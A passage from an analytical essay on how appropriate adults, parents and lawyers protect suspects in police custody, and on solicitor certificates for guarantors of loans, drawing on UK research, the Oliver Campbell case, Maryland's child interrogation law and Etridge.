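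The records do not show when the adult arrived, so the researchers also studied the cases of 32 children aged 13 to 17, in eight custody suites, between May 2021 and May 2022. They spoke to the children while the police were still holding them, nearly always in their cells, and where possible to the adults, lawyers and officers involved.

On average these children waited eleven and a half hours for their interview. Eleven of them had an appropriate adult from an agency or a local authority, and all eleven first met that person just before the interview. The other 21 had a relative or friend. Thirteen of these relatives and friends saw the child soon after the arrest, but all except one had no further contact until the interview. Seven more had no contact before the interview. One mother spoke to her son through the cell intercom because he was having a panic attack.

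Lawyers did not arrive any earlier. Of the 29 children who had a lawyer, 25 first spoke to the lawyer around the time of the interview, and only four had a telephone call with the lawyer before then.

The sample probably overstates the wait. The police held these 32 children for an average of fourteen and a half hours, compared with about eleven and a half for the children in the custody records, perhaps because a child who stays longer is more likely to be there when a researcher visits. But even about eleven and a half hours is a long time for a child to spend mostly alone, and 54% of the children in the records stayed overnight.

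Children's right to speak to their appropriate adult at any time meant little in practice, because custody staff controlled the door and the telephone. A 14-year-old boy asked for his mother, and an officer agreed to arrange a call, but six hours after arriving the boy had spoken only to the police and the researcher. The police eventually used an agency worker instead, telling him that his mother might be a witness. Another agency worker saw no point in coming early, since she would only have to sit at the front desk. Some services would not come out late at night. In Cumbria, however, where the force expects staff to contact appropriate adults early, inspectors found that the adults generally arrived promptly.

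### What happens before anyone arrives

By the time the appropriate adult joins the child, the custody officer has already authorised detention. Officers refused to authorise detention in fewer than 1% of cases, and Code C does not require them to ask for the suspect's views. The child has also answered questions about his health and self-harm, often at a desk where others can hear, and said whether he wants a lawyer.

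The decision whether to have a lawyer is the one most open to influence. A boy of 14 turned down a lawyer because he didn't want to wait for one. He left about three hours before his two friends, who had asked for lawyers, although much of their delay came from a referral that had gone astray. In the custody records, children who requested legal advice stayed 140 minutes longer on average. Part of the difference is because lawyers attend the more serious cases, but the boy's concern about delay was reasonable. An officer who truthfully answers a direct question about the delay, as Code C allows, may persuade a tired child to give up his most useful protection, and the appropriate adult will not have heard the conversation.

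Being held in a cell also affects children, whether or not anyone intends it. Sixteen of the 32 children said they had eaten nothing. Seventeen of the 19 who were asked felt that being in the cell was part of their punishment, and one interviewing officer agreed that time in a noisy cell helps to put children off crime. Psychologists have long warned that vulnerable suspects give too much weight to short-term gains such as being allowed home, and every hour alone makes going home more attractive. The researchers began observing at the custody suite, so they could say little about what officers had told the children during the arrest or on the drive there.

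An appropriate adult who arrives late can still correct some earlier decisions, such as a refusal of legal advice. Two 17-year-olds declined legal advice until an agency worker insisted, and one of them later said she was pleased. The mother of a 13-year-old also insisted on it for her son, who she said would agree to anything to get out. But another agency worker accepted a boy's refusal because he was 17 and seemed sure, although the boy told the researchers that he didn't know what a lawyer was for.

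An appropriate adult who appears early may also achieve very little. A custody officer asked an agency worker who was there on another case to stand by while a boy of 15 heard his rights. This met Code C's requirement that the rights be repeated in front of an appropriate adult, but she did not speak to him, so he could not tell her that he was due to sit his first GCSE, a national school exam, the next morning. Nearly three hours later he told a researcher, who passed it on. Police interviewed him at half past two in the morning and released him at half past five.

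Some police forces have tried changing what happens when a child declines a lawyer. Where police were testing this, two boys aged 15 and 16 said they didn't want a lawyer, and the custody officers arranged one anyway. They told the 16-year-old that he could still refuse to see the lawyer who came, but only after discussing it with his appropriate adult.

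## What appropriate adults do in interviews and what their presence changes

During interviews, most appropriate adults say very little. Evans (1993) read police transcripts of interviews with young suspects from six stations in one force and found that about three quarters of the appropriate adults contributed nothing. Heini (2020) recounts in *Discursive manifestations of the statutory child-adult divide in police interviews with suspects* that some of the relatives who did speak were hostile, either scolding the child for getting into trouble or criticising the police for holding him.

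An appropriate adult has no reason to interrupt a clear and fair question, so her silence is not always a failure. To judge her conduct, a researcher also has to know how often she had a reason to speak.

### Occasions taken and missed

Farrugia and Gabbert, in *The ‘appropriate adult’* (2019), tried to count those occasions. They asked five police forces for interviews with suspects who had a mental disorder and were under investigation for a serious offence, and obtained 27 transcripts from 2002 to 2015. Twenty concerned murder or attempted murder, and the rest rape or sexual assault. An appropriate adult was present at every interview and a lawyer at 23. Twelve suspects admitted the offence in full, three admitted part of it and twelve denied it.

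The researchers built a coding framework from Code C and earlier studies, and one of them applied it to each transcript. An intervention counted as appropriate if it fitted the guidance, such as telling the officer that the suspect had misunderstood a question, and as inappropriate if it fell outside the appropriate adult's role, such as questioning the suspect. The researcher recorded a missed intervention wherever the guidance gave the appropriate adult a reason to step in and she didn't.

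The average interview contained 1.04 appropriate interventions, 0.33 inappropriate ones and 7.48 missed ones. Over 27 interviews, that is about 28 appropriate interventions and 202 missed ones, so the appropriate adults intervened appropriately on roughly 12% of the occasions that called for it. Most of them probably intervened less often than the average, because the spread of the figures implies that at least one person made six or more of the 28 interventions. In about four of the 28, the appropriate adult told the officer that the suspect was still awake, and all of those seem to have come from the same person.

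The commonest missed occasions were these:

| What the appropriate adult let pass | Average per interview | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| The officer challenged the suspect inappropriately | 1.41 | 38 |
| The suspect misunderstood a question or needed it clarified | 1.19 | 32 |
| Nobody acknowledged the suspect's distress or mental health problems | 1.11 | 30 |
| The suspect was guessing | 0.74 | 20 |
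| The interview ran long or the suspect did not get a break | 0.67 | 18 |
| The officer did not check that the suspect understood his rights | 0.63 | 17 |
| The officer led the suspect or suggested answers | 0.59 | 16 |
| The officer did not check that the suspect understood the caution | 0.26 | 7 |

Including a few rarer types, the list totals about 7.1 missed occasions per interview, slightly below the overall average Farrugia and Gabbert report.

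The count depends heavily on judgement. A serving police officer separately coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the researcher 95% of the time, which shows that two people can apply the framework in the same way, but not that every occasion they counted called for the appropriate adult to speak. In the 17 interviews where the appropriate adult did not prompt the officer to check the suspect's grasp of his rights, she may have checked it in private beforehand. A transcript also leaves out a reassuring hand on the arm, or a look that makes a detective slow down. When a lawyer was present, the appropriate adult might reasonably have let the lawyer, who was trained to do it, object to an unfair challenge.

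The count could also be too low, because some suspects give no sign that anything is wrong. According to *Identification and support of autistic individuals within the UK Criminal Justice System*, the limited research so far suggests that autistic adults are no more likely than others to absorb a leading suggestion into their memories, but may be more likely to go along with one knowingly. If they do, the interview record would show only that they agreed with the detective.

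Even if half of the missed occasions did not really call for intervention, the appropriate adults would have intervened on only about 22% of all the occasions that did. It is harder to say how far the result applies to ordinary cases. The study included only suspects who gave the police an account, so it left out those who answered "no comment" throughout, some of whom may have had the best help. An interview about a burglary like Sean's would probably be shorter, with fewer chances to intervene, but a solicitor would be less likely to be there to make up for a volunteer's silence.

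Farrugia and Gabbert also cite Pierpoint's survey of volunteers as evidence of passivity. The volunteers described their own call-outs in a questionnaire, and they reported contributing more than parents and social workers had in earlier research. People may well overstate their own contribution, so the survey does not settle whether volunteers are more active.

### What they say when they speak

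In the largest study, an older one titled *Efficacy of the Appropriate Adult Safeguard During Police Interviewing*, Medford, Gudjonsson and Pearse (2003) analysed 501 taped interviews with suspects whom the Metropolitan Police had held in London in February 1997. Of these, 365 were with adults and 136 with juveniles, which then meant suspects under 17. The appropriate adults made more than four appropriate interventions for every inappropriate one, compared with about three in the later transcripts. They mostly helped to complete the legal and procedural formalities.

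Heini, a linguist, objects that this kind of coding ignores the conversation around each remark and that a single remark can serve several purposes. If an appropriate adult asks what a word means, she may be both helping the suspect communicate and showing the detective that his question was unfair. Heini instead studied in detail a small number of recordings from two English police forces, including ten with suspects aged 17. Every appropriate adult spoke at the start, if only to confirm a name. Once the officers began asking about the offence, only four of the ten said anything, and all four were relatives.

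Much of what those four said was modestly useful. One mother named the street where her son's friend lived. When an officer asked 17-year-old Ben how long a friend had "been at that address", Ben didn't understand. The officer quickly rephrased the question, and Ben's father put it even more simply. Another boy, Gavin, had trouble telling the time and could not agree with the officer on the order of events. His grandfather calmed him down, and the officer eventually identified the problem.

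Some interventions did harm. An officer asked a boy called Eric whether anyone had explained the caution to him before, and Eric said "sort of". His appropriate adult, who was not a relative, interrupted to say that they had already been through it, and the officer dropped the explanation he had been about to give. Eric then agreed with everything the officer said about the caution. The adult may have been telling the truth, but Eric's answer suggested that their earlier talk had not made the caution clear to him.

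Jack's mother was his appropriate adult when police interviewed him on suspicion of possessing drugs with intent to supply. She answered questions for him, insisted he was no dealer and, near the end, urged him to tell the officers he was a user, which they had already written down. The officers became impatient with her and closed the interview without asking Jack's solicitor whether she had anything to add. Gavin's grandfather also said more than was wise when the officer invited a last comment. He said he found the allegation of sexual assault hard to believe because the boy had "had things happen to him", which Gavin may not have wanted the police to know.

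Inappropriate interventions were rare in both of the larger studies, but a simple tally counts them the same as trivial ones. Eric's appropriate adult stopped an explanation of his right to silence, which would have counted as one inappropriate intervention.

### Why they hold back

The police do not always explain the role clearly to the appropriate adult. According to Heini, Medford and colleagues found that officers read out the official description of the role in 79% of cases. In Heini's own recordings, officers instructed eight of the ten appropriate adults. One force apparently used a prepared text to tell them to "ensure" that the interview was fair, although under Code C their role is only to observe whether it is. Heini points out that this wording makes the appropriate adult responsible for policing the police. Appropriate adults cannot ensure that an interview is fair because they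 have no power to stop it.

Officers in the other force explained the role in their own words and often left out part of it. Three of them added a warning not to answer for the suspect. The warning is correct and would have been useful to Jack's mother, but a nervous parent may take it as a hint to keep quiet. Jack's mother had heard the prepared text, and when the officer asked whether she understood what it "roughly means", she said, "I think so."

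Volunteers know the procedure better but have their own reasons to hold back. Pierpoint (2006), in *Reconstructing the Role of the Appropriate Adult in England and Wales*, found that volunteers cared about proper procedure as well as welfare, but had to work within a system that put crime control and efficient management first. The purpose of the role is also unsettled, which Dehaghani criticises, so a volunteer who thinks she is there to comfort the suspect may not think it is her job to challenge an improper question.

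Pierpoint proposes that a lawyer should always attend alongside the volunteer. The lawyer would have a clear right to object, but lawyers, too, sometimes fail to do so. Kemp and Hodgson, in *England and Wales*, examined 12 recorded interviews with suspects aged 13 to 17. In four of them, officers gave the caution and then pressed the young person to tell the truth, in one case calling this "your best choice here". Telling a child that he need not speak and then asking him to promise the truth is confusing at best. A lawyer was present at all four interviews, but none challenged what the officers had said.

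Some appropriate adults may also misjudge what kind of interview they are in. Most of those in Kemp and Hodgson's focus group thought that voluntary interviews did not deal formally with a crime. They normally advised young suspects to have a lawyer, but not for voluntary interviews, even though a court can use the answers as evidence. In one of the recordings, an officer told a young suspect that he could leave a voluntary interview but might be arrested if he did. An appropriate adult who thought the interview was informal would have had little reason to question whether the boy was there by choice.

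### Presence without speech

Counting how often an appropriate adult intervenes could miss most of what they contribute. Medford and colleagues concluded that although appropriate adults said and did little, their presence appeared to have "a decisive effect" on how the police and legal representatives behaved. Jessiman and Cameron (2017) summarise the study in *The role of the appropriate adult in supporting vulnerable adults in custody* and describe the police's approach to interviewing as fairer when an appropriate adult was present. Solicitors were also more likely to attend these interviews with vulnerable adults.

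If presence has this effect, a volunteer who sits silently through Sean's interview may still be protecting him, because the detective phrases his questions more carefully in front of her. The police already taped their interviews in 1997, so her presence would have to make him more careful than the tape alone does. That is plausible because she can complain to an inspector the same afternoon, whereas a court might not hear the recording for months, if ever.

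But Medford and colleagues compared interviews in which appropriate adults had not been assigned at random. Custody officers choose which adult suspects get one, partly according to how serious the offence is and whether a solicitor insists. An officer may question a murder suspect more carefully because the evidence is sure to be scrutinised, and may be gentler with a man who is visibly ill, whether or not an appropriate adult is present. The same doubt applies to the conduct of lawyers, because a solicitor who insists on an appropriate adult is likely to be active anyway.

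An invented example shows how large a false effect could be. In it, appropriate adults make no difference, and officers question fairly in 80% of interviews that a solicitor attends and 50% of those without one. If solicitors attend 90% of interviews with an appropriate adult and 30% of the others, officers will question fairly in 77% of interviews with an appropriate adult and 59% of those without. The whole gap of 18 percentage points comes from the solicitors. A researcher could compare only interviews that a solicitor attended, but those with and without an appropriate adult might still involve different kinds of suspects and offences.

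In the interview transcripts that Farrugia and Gabbert studied, an appropriate adult was always present and a lawyer nearly always was. Officers still made about 38 inappropriate challenges and led the suspect about 16 times without the appropriate adult objecting. The adult's presence therefore did not make the questioning reliably fair. Officers might have behaved worse without a witness, but the study had no interviews without an appropriate adult for comparison.

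An appropriate adult's presence can also change what the suspect says. Ian, another of the 17-year-olds in Heini's recordings, had his mother beside him when an officer asked whether anyone at a festival had taken drugs. He said no. The officer said he knew Ian's mum was there and asked again. Ian then said he had heard that some people were taking them. His mother had said nothing. If she had been a stranger, Ian might have been franker from the start. That would have given the police better evidence but might not have been better for him.

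### Either side of an eighteenth birthday

Heini also studied nine interviews with suspects aged 18, none of whom had an appropriate adult. The comparison is promising because suspects' legal position changes overnight at 18, though they are hardly different from when they were 17. Some of the 18-year-olds had the same trouble giving practical details as the younger suspects. Olivia, for example, knew how to get to her grandmother's bungalow but not its address, and she had no appropriate adult there to supply it.

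After reciting the caution, officers explained it in plainer words to nine of the ten suspects aged 17 and seven of the nine aged 18. The exception among the 17-year-olds was Eric, whose appropriate adult had interrupted. With so few interviews, the difference between the age groups could easily be due to chance.

The two forces differed more than the two age groups did. Officers in one force explained the caution in all 11 interviews, whatever the suspect's age. Officers in the other explained it in five of eight interviews, to four of the five 17-year-olds and one of the three 18-year-olds. Age or the appropriate adult may have made a difference in the second force, but three 18-year-olds are too few to establish this. In the first force, an appropriate adult could not have increased how often the caution was explained, because officers explained it to everyone.

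An explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. Officers asked two suspects, both aged 17, to explain the caution back to them, and neither could. One, Charlie, thought it meant he was under arrest "for a robbery or something". The officers then explained it but did not ask either suspect to try again.

Heini studied how people talk in these interviews and did not set out to measure the effect of the appropriate adult. A larger version of the same comparison could measure it. Researchers could collect several hundred recordings of suspects interviewed within a few months of their eighteenth birthday, from the same forces and for similar offences, and note whether a lawyer attended. People who did not know the suspect's age could then rate only the officers' questions, with any mention of an appropriate adult removed. But other protections for children also end at 18, so the comparison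 would measure the combined effect of those protections and the appropriate adult.

A change in the age limit offers a way around this problem. In 1997 people had an automatic right to an appropriate adult until they turned 17, and they now have it until they turn 18. If enough old recordings survive, researchers could check whether the questioning of 17-year-olds changed when they gained the right, and compare this with any change for 18-year-olds over the same years. Other reforms for 17-year-olds at about the same time could still make it hard to tell what caused any difference.

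For vulnerable adults a randomised trial would be better still, though it would be wrong to refuse Sean an appropriate adult just to see what happens to him. Forces without an organised scheme could instead introduce one area by area in random order, using the areas still waiting as a comparison. To test whether speaking up adds anything to just being present, a scheme could train a randomly chosen half of its volunteers to recognise the occasions that Farrugia and Gabbert listed and to speak up. Every suspect would still have an appropriate adult. If officers asked fewer leading questions and suspects understood the caution better when the trained volunteers attended, that would show that suspects are worse off when the other volunteers stay silent.

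### What suspects say about the help

Vulnerable suspects say they need company and help communicating. Jessiman and Cameron held discussions with 13 adults, eight with learning disabilities and five with mental health problems, all of whom police had interviewed in custody at least once. Only six had ever had an appropriate adult. Several had not known they could have one, and some had been too unwell at the time to remember whether anyone had offered them one.

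One man had refused an appropriate adult because he found the idea unnecessary and patronising. Others in his group said they needed someone there to stop the police "putting words in your mouth". The group also disagreed about whether that person should be a relative or a professional. One participant felt bad about what the interview had put his mother through, since she had no experience of such things and could not help him.

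Both groups cared about the appropriate adult's manner and personal qualities. The 25 professionals whom Jessiman and Cameron interviewed, including scheme managers, police staff and appropriate adults, tended to put prompt attendance first. Funders often judged schemes only by response time. Speed also matters to suspects in custody, but a scheme could meet its response target even if its volunteers never spoke.

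Jessiman and Cameron review earlier studies with similar findings. Fifteen adults with learning disabilities told Leggett and colleagues in 2007 that having someone they knew and could trust mattered most, although they worried about their privacy if that person was a relative or friend. Nine others, whom Howard and colleagues interviewed in 2015, thought an appropriate adult could make them less afraid but were unsure how much practical help one could be. All these groups were small, and the 13 adults were recruited through organisations already supporting them, so people with no support may have different experiences.

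The appropriate adults in Jessiman and Cameron's study also saw comforting suspects as part of their job. Most of the professionals acknowledged that this helped the police too, because an interview can go ahead once an angry or tearful suspect has calmed down. One appropriate adult said part of the role was making sure that the police "get the results they need". A calmer suspect may follow the questions better, but he may also keep answering them when it would be safer to stop and ask for a solicitor.

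## How results depend on who the third party is

How well a third party protects the person being asked to consent depends on whom the third party serves, what they know and what they can stop. Code C gives every appropriate adult the same duties, but Sean's mother, a social worker and a trained volunteer are unlikely to carry them out in the same way. His mother probably cares about him more than anyone else at the station, but she may also be angry with him, and she has never sat through a police interview. A defence lawyer has sat through hundreds but may have little personal attachment to Sean. Outside the police station, a solicitor sometimes advises a person who is about to guarantee someone else's debt, then signs a certificate for the bank confirming that the advice was given.

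### Parents who want the truth told

Some American states have tried to protect children in custody by requiring a parent or other "interested adult" to be present, or at least available to talk to the child, before the child waives the right to silence. Massachusetts normally requires such an adult for a child under 14. The rule helps only if the adult tells the child that they can stay silent and that doing so may be wise. When the psychologist Thomas Grisso studied police questioning of juveniles in the 1970s, most parents gave their children no advice, and those who did were more likely to advise talking than silence. Barry Feld, a law professor, later studied interrogations of 16- and 17-year-olds in Minnesota. Few parents attended, and some of those who did joined the officers in urging the child to tell the truth.

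Police still meet parents who insist that their child cooperate. Marcus Jones, the police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland, complained to The Baltimore Banner that lawyers' advice now overrides these parents.

These parents may mean well. They may have spent years teaching the child to own up, which usually ends the trouble at home but can start a prosecution at a police station. A parent who is sure the child is innocent may also see no risk in answering questions.

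Relatives can harm the person they are supporting by revealing what they know. The researchers who met 32 children in police custody also listened to recordings of 18 of the children's police interviews. In one, officers asked a 16-year-old boy about a box of cannabis in his bedroom. He said he was looking after it for a friend and hadn't known what was inside. His sister, who was his appropriate adult, then told the officers that she had smelt cannabis coming from his room a couple of nights earlier, and he admitted smoking it. A volunteer could not have made that mistake, because they would not have been in the home to notice the smell.

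Another boy's stepfather interrupted six times, the last time to say he had a witness's telephone number that the boy had just denied having. The boy's lawyer told the stepfather to let the boy answer for himself, and the stepfather did not interrupt again. A relative who wants to help can't easily tell which facts are useful and which are dangerous unless someone in the room knows the law.

### Oliver Campbell and his foster mother

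In July 1990 a gunman killed Baldev Singh Hoondle during an attempted robbery of his shop in Hackney, east London. That November police arrested Oliver Campbell, who was 19 and had suffered brain damage as an infant. He had bought a cap like one that police found near the shop. Detectives interviewed him 14 times in three days. Holroyde (2024), in *Oliver Campbell v R*, sets out who was with him in these interviews and what he said:

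| Interview | Who was with him | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody independent | Denied the shooting, but thought he might have dropped his cap in the shop |
| 2 to 9 | A solicitor and an appropriate adult | Denied knowing anything about it, then often answered "no comment" |
| 11 | His foster mother | Said he had shot the man by accident |
| 12 | His foster mother | Asked for a solicitor, and the police stopped |
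| 13 and 14 | A solicitor and a social worker | Answered "no comment" to every question |

Jean Jackson had fostered Campbell since 1986. She came to the station on the evening of 1 December and talked to him for about 20 minutes. An officer then asked her to act as appropriate adult in a further interview, and she agreed. She and Campbell signed the custody record to say they were willing to go ahead without a solicitor. Campbell said something inside him wanted to tell the truth, and in the interview he said he had hired a gun, carried it in a holster made of string and pulled the trigger by accident. The next day he and Jackson wanted a solicitor.

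The suspect's companion was one of several things that changed between the interviews in the table. By the eleventh interview, Campbell had spent more than a day in custody and been questioned ten times. Before that interview started, he had also said that he wanted to tell the truth. The clearest difference is that a solicitor attended the final interviews. The solicitor objected to further questions, and Campbell answered none after talking to him.

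Jackson had better formal qualifications than most appropriate adults, since she lectured in child care and sat as a magistrate. But neither job required her to know how Campbell's memory worked. Even the experts did not know until years later, when a psychologist retested him and found that his ability to hold information in mind was extremely low, well below what his IQ would suggest. A man with that difficulty may lose track of a question while answering it, and someone who has lived with him may be too used to his way of talking to notice.

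Alison Beck, a psychologist who gave evidence at Campbell's last appeal, argues in The Justice Gap's *Why do false confessions happen* that Jackson's presence made matters worse. Campbell loved Jackson and feared disappointing her, which gave him another reason to say whatever would satisfy everyone and end the interview. To show how readily he goes along with people, Beck falsely told him in a later interview that they had once met in a fish shop. He did not object, and over time he described what he had bought there.

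The fish shop exercise shows that Campbell would build on a false suggestion, but it took place many years after the murder and cannot establish what he felt in front of his foster mother in 1990. Beck's account of Campbell's shame is a reconstruction, though a plausible one, and it describes a pressure that no stranger could have put on him.

A jury convicted Campbell in 1991, and the judge sentenced him to life imprisonment. In his 1994 appeal, he argued in part that the judge had not warned the jury about confessions made with no independent person present. The Court of Appeal replied that the case against him did not depend substantially on those confessions, because he had also confessed in front of Jackson. It said its view would have been very different if she had not been there. Her attendance therefore did little to protect Campbell in the interview, but it made his confession sounder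 evidence for the prosecution.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the court in November 2022. According to the CCRC's *Campbell Oliver*, the trial judge did not have all the relevant information when he let the jury hear the confessions. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in September 2024. By then, Campbell had served more than ten years in prison and over twenty on licence.

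The court held that new expert evidence about Campbell's mental state might have changed the judge's rulings or the jury's view of the confessions, and that arguments about whether Jackson could act effectively would have been "very different". It did not find that Campbell was innocent or that Jackson had been unfit for the role. It refused to consider a claim that a detective had arranged matters so that no solicitor would attend, because it saw no evidence for it. The prosecution wanted a retrial, but the court decided against one because Campbell could not be expected to explain, more than thirty years later, why he had said what he did.

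### A lawyer before the questions begin

Under Maryland's Child Interrogation Protection Act, as passed in 2022, police may not question a child in custody until the child has consulted a lawyer in person, by telephone or by video. They must also notify a parent or guardian. The ACLU of Maryland's *Myths and Facts About Youth Justice Reform Laws* explains that the child cannot skip the consultation but may then answer questions without the lawyer. Police can question a child without the consultation if they reasonably believe there is an imminent threat to public safety, but only about that threat.

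The Banner names California, Hawaii, Utah and North Carolina as states with similar laws. The states differ in how much they trust parents. North Carolina, for instance, has long accepted a parent in place of a lawyer for children under 16, which makes sense only if parents and lawyers do much the same job.

In Maryland, public defenders, the state-paid lawyers for people who cannot afford their own, answer a hotline at any hour. They serve the child and know the law. The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Child Interrogation Protection Act (CIPA)* cites research by Viljoen and colleagues which found that 78% of children aged 11 to 13, 63% of those aged 14 and 15, and 35% of those aged 16 and 17 fail to see why their rights in an interrogation matter. A lawyer can explain in a few minutes what a recited warning leaves unclear. But once the call ends, a child who decides to talk will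 face the detectives without anyone to object to a misleading question.

Maryland's hotline data show how many calls were made, but not how many children still agreed to questioning afterwards. They therefore can't be compared with the usual waiver rate for young people, which researchers quoted by the Banner put at about 90%. Over 11 months the hotline took 23 calls about children arrested in Baltimore City and 26 about those arrested in Baltimore County. The low numbers raised suspicions that police were ignoring the Act, but they could equally mean that officers had stopped trying to question children because they expected the lawyer to advise silence.

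Mike Lewis, the sheriff of Wicomico County, told the Banner that the lawyers advise children not to talk "almost always without exception". Alycia Capozello, a deputy public defender in Baltimore, replied that the lawyers judge each situation individually. Even if Lewis is right, a child can ignore the advice. Maryland could find out whether the calls affect how many children answer questions by recording whether each child did so after the call, and comparing the results with those for similar children arrested before the Act.

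Of the 32 children in police custody, 29 had a lawyer. The researchers knew how 31 of the children responded to the police, and 22 of those (71%) answered "no comment". In four of these cases the lawyer also read out a prepared statement. Of the other nine children, four admitted the offence, four denied it, and one admitted one offence and denied another.

The lawyers' advice probably explains some of that silence. Several lawyers said they were more likely to advise "no comment" to a child, who might get carried away and say something damaging. One 14-year-old boy found the advice so hard to follow that his lawyer had to keep reminding him of it during the interview. But another child said he mostly decided for himself, whatever his lawyer advised, and the 14-year-old who turned down a lawyer because he didn't want to wait had been planning to say "no comment" anyway. Only three children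 had no lawyer, and who had one was not decided at random, so the sample cannot show how much difference the lawyers made.

A silent interview is not always a success for the lawyer either. Police took no further action in 20 of the 32 cases, which suits a child who wants to go home and forget about it. But a child has to admit a minor offence to have a chance of a warning or a referral to a youth offending team, so silence may send a case to court that might have ended at the station. Under the English caution, silence can also count against a suspect at trial. To weigh these risks for each child, a lawyer needs to know what evidence the police have. Lawyers in the study said that officers often held some of it back, and that this was partly why they advised silence.

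Some lawyers also missed chances to help. Police arrested a 13-year-old boy for robbery around midnight and did not interview him until the following afternoon. The interviewing officer accepted from the start that the boy did not match the description of the robbers, who were adults. His lawyer did not press for his release, and the police kept him for another two hours.

### The evidence police lose

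Jamie Dykes, the chief prosecutor in Wicomico County, told the Banner that the Maryland Act has removed a way of building cases. Most adult suspects agree to talk, she said, "and that gives us an edge, right?" She could not give examples of lost evidence, because nobody knows what a child would have said. Sheriff Lewis gave an example. After a shooting in Salisbury, Maryland, killed one person and injured six, his deputies caught a youth they suspected of carrying a gun. The youth called the hotline, and the deputies got no interview.

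Supporters of the Act reply that police have other ways to investigate and that false confessions waste their time too. The public defender's office points out that 36% of people exonerated of crimes they were convicted of as children had falsely confessed, compared with 10% of those convicted as adults. For crimes allegedly committed before the age of 14, the figure was 86%. These figures show that false confessions have played a large part in convicting innocent children, but they cover only wrongful convictions that came to light, so they don't measure how often children confess falsely in police interviews. Neither side can therefore say how many true confessions the Act prevents for each false one it prevents.

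The police are surely right that they lose some true confessions, and in a killing with no willing witnesses that is a serious loss. Part of that loss, however, comes from the right to silence itself, because a child who fully understood the warning and kept quiet would deprive the detectives of the same evidence. If a lawyer only supplies the understanding the child lacked, the police are losing confessions they could get only because the child did not understand the warning.

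That reply is weaker if Lewis is right about the advice. A lawyer who tells every caller to say nothing may also change the mind of a 17-year-old who understood the warning and wanted to confess. The 17-year-old may still be better off, but the lawyer has done more than help someone make a free choice. A third party may therefore make consent harder to obtain by bringing their own opinion, as well as by helping the person understand more.

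Clyde Boatwright, who leads a police union in Maryland, considers the call unnecessary because a judge can watch body camera footage to see whether a child understood the warning and whether anyone pressured him. The footage would be more useful for detecting pressure than for judging understanding, because a child who nods at the warning looks much the same whether or not he understood it. The judge also sees the footage only after the child has confessed.

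Ivan Bates, Baltimore's chief prosecutor, proposed that the lawyer attend in person and help the child and the family decide whether talking would help the child's case. J. Sandy Bartlett, who co-sponsored the Act, called this unacceptable and saw no reason the conversation could not happen by telephone. A lawyer in the room could see that a child was exhausted, and could stay for the questions. But if no lawyer could come, a rule requiring attendance would leave the child waiting in custody, and experience in England suggests that a tired child will give up a great deal to shorten the wait.

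### The solicitor who signs a certificate

Banks often lend to small businesses with the owner's home as security. If the owner's wife shares the home, the bank needs her agreement, and it usually leaves her husband to obtain it. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, which reached the House of Lords in 1993, a husband told his wife that the charge on their house was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it. The overdraft grew to more than £154,000, and the bank tried to recover all of it from the house. The judges held that the bank could enforce the charge against her only up to £60,000, because it had done too little to make sure she knew what she was signing.

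Banks generally avoided meeting the wife and instead asked a solicitor to confirm in writing that he had explained the documents to her. According to Mondaq's *Banks solicitors face new requirements to minimise risk of undue influence*, banks did this to protect themselves, and solicitors criticised the practice for failing to protect either the wives or the banks adequately. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords heard eight appeals, most of them about wives in this position. The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew this, and that the system was a charade.

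Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, kept the certificate but set out what must be done before it is given. The bank has to act whenever the relationship between borrower and guarantor is not commercial, such as that between husband and wife, an unmarried couple, or an employer and a junior employee. A bank clerk only has to notice who is guaranteeing whose debt, not decide whether a particular wife is dominated by her husband. A custody officer, by contrast, has to judge whether Sean is vulnerable and may get it wrong.

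Joint loans to a couple do not normally trigger the rule, because both partners appear to benefit. Simler (2025), in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, extended the rule to joint loans that partly pay off one partner's own debts, unless that part is trivial. Catherine Waller-Edwards had owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. Under the influence of her partner, a builder, she exchanged both for a house he was building, then joined him in mortgaging it. The bank understood that just over a tenth of the loan would pay off his car loan and credit cards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to require the bank to take the protective steps.

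The bank must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants a solicitor's confirmation and ask her to choose the solicitor. It must supply the facts about her husband's debts and the new loan. The solicitor then meets her face to face, without her husband, and covers at least these points in ordinary language:

- what the documents are, and that she could lose her home or become bankrupt
- how much she would be liable for, whether the bank could increase the loan without asking her, and what else could repay it
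- that she has a choice, and that it is hers alone
- whether she wants to go ahead, or would like the solicitor to negotiate, for example for a lower limit

He also has to tell her that the bank will use his involvement against her if she later claims that her husband pressured her or that she didn't understand. He needs her permission to send the certificate.

A solicitor's explanation would probably have protected Mrs O'Brien, because learning that the charge had no £60,000 limit would have exposed her husband's false statement. It would do much less for a woman who knows what she is signing but is afraid of what will happen at home if she refuses. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if she was not. Lord Nicholls rejected that as a general duty because he thought such an inquiry would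 be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive, and that the questions would outrage many wives.

The certificate is therefore mainly evidence of understanding, although the danger that led to it is often that consent is not voluntary. Lord Nicholls accepted that some wives would still sign under pressure. Simler says the same of the current law, adding that the steps reduce the risk enough for a bank to lend reasonably. Many people may be left exposed. A report that Simler cites from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, suggests that as many as one in six women in the United Kingdom has experienced financial abuse by a current or former partner.

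If the solicitor advises badly, his certificate leaves the wife worse off against the bank than having none, because the bank can normally still rely on it unless the bank knew or should have realised that something was wrong. Her remedy is to sue the solicitor for damages, but proving what he said in a half-hour meeting years ago is harder than pointing to a missing certificate, and the bank can take the house in the meantime.

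Lord Nicholls was frank that the certificate serves the bank. In his version, the bank writes to tell the wife that it wants the confirmation "for its own protection". Simler, summarising the same step 24 years later, wrote "for her own protection". The change may be a slip, but the older wording gives the wife a better idea of why she is seeing a solicitor.

### Payment, loyalty and the wish to please

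The solicitor who advises the wife may also act for her husband. Lord Nicholls recognised that she might hold back in front of such a solicitor, and that he might put her interests second, perhaps without realising it. Lord Nicholls still allowed the arrangement because a separate solicitor would cost more, the husband would usually have to pay, and some wives would rather see someone they know. A solicitor who finds a real conflict must stop acting for her, but he has to judge this himself, while a regular client hopes he will find none. In the Waller-Edwards loan, one solicitor acted for Ms Waller-Edwards, her partner and the bank.

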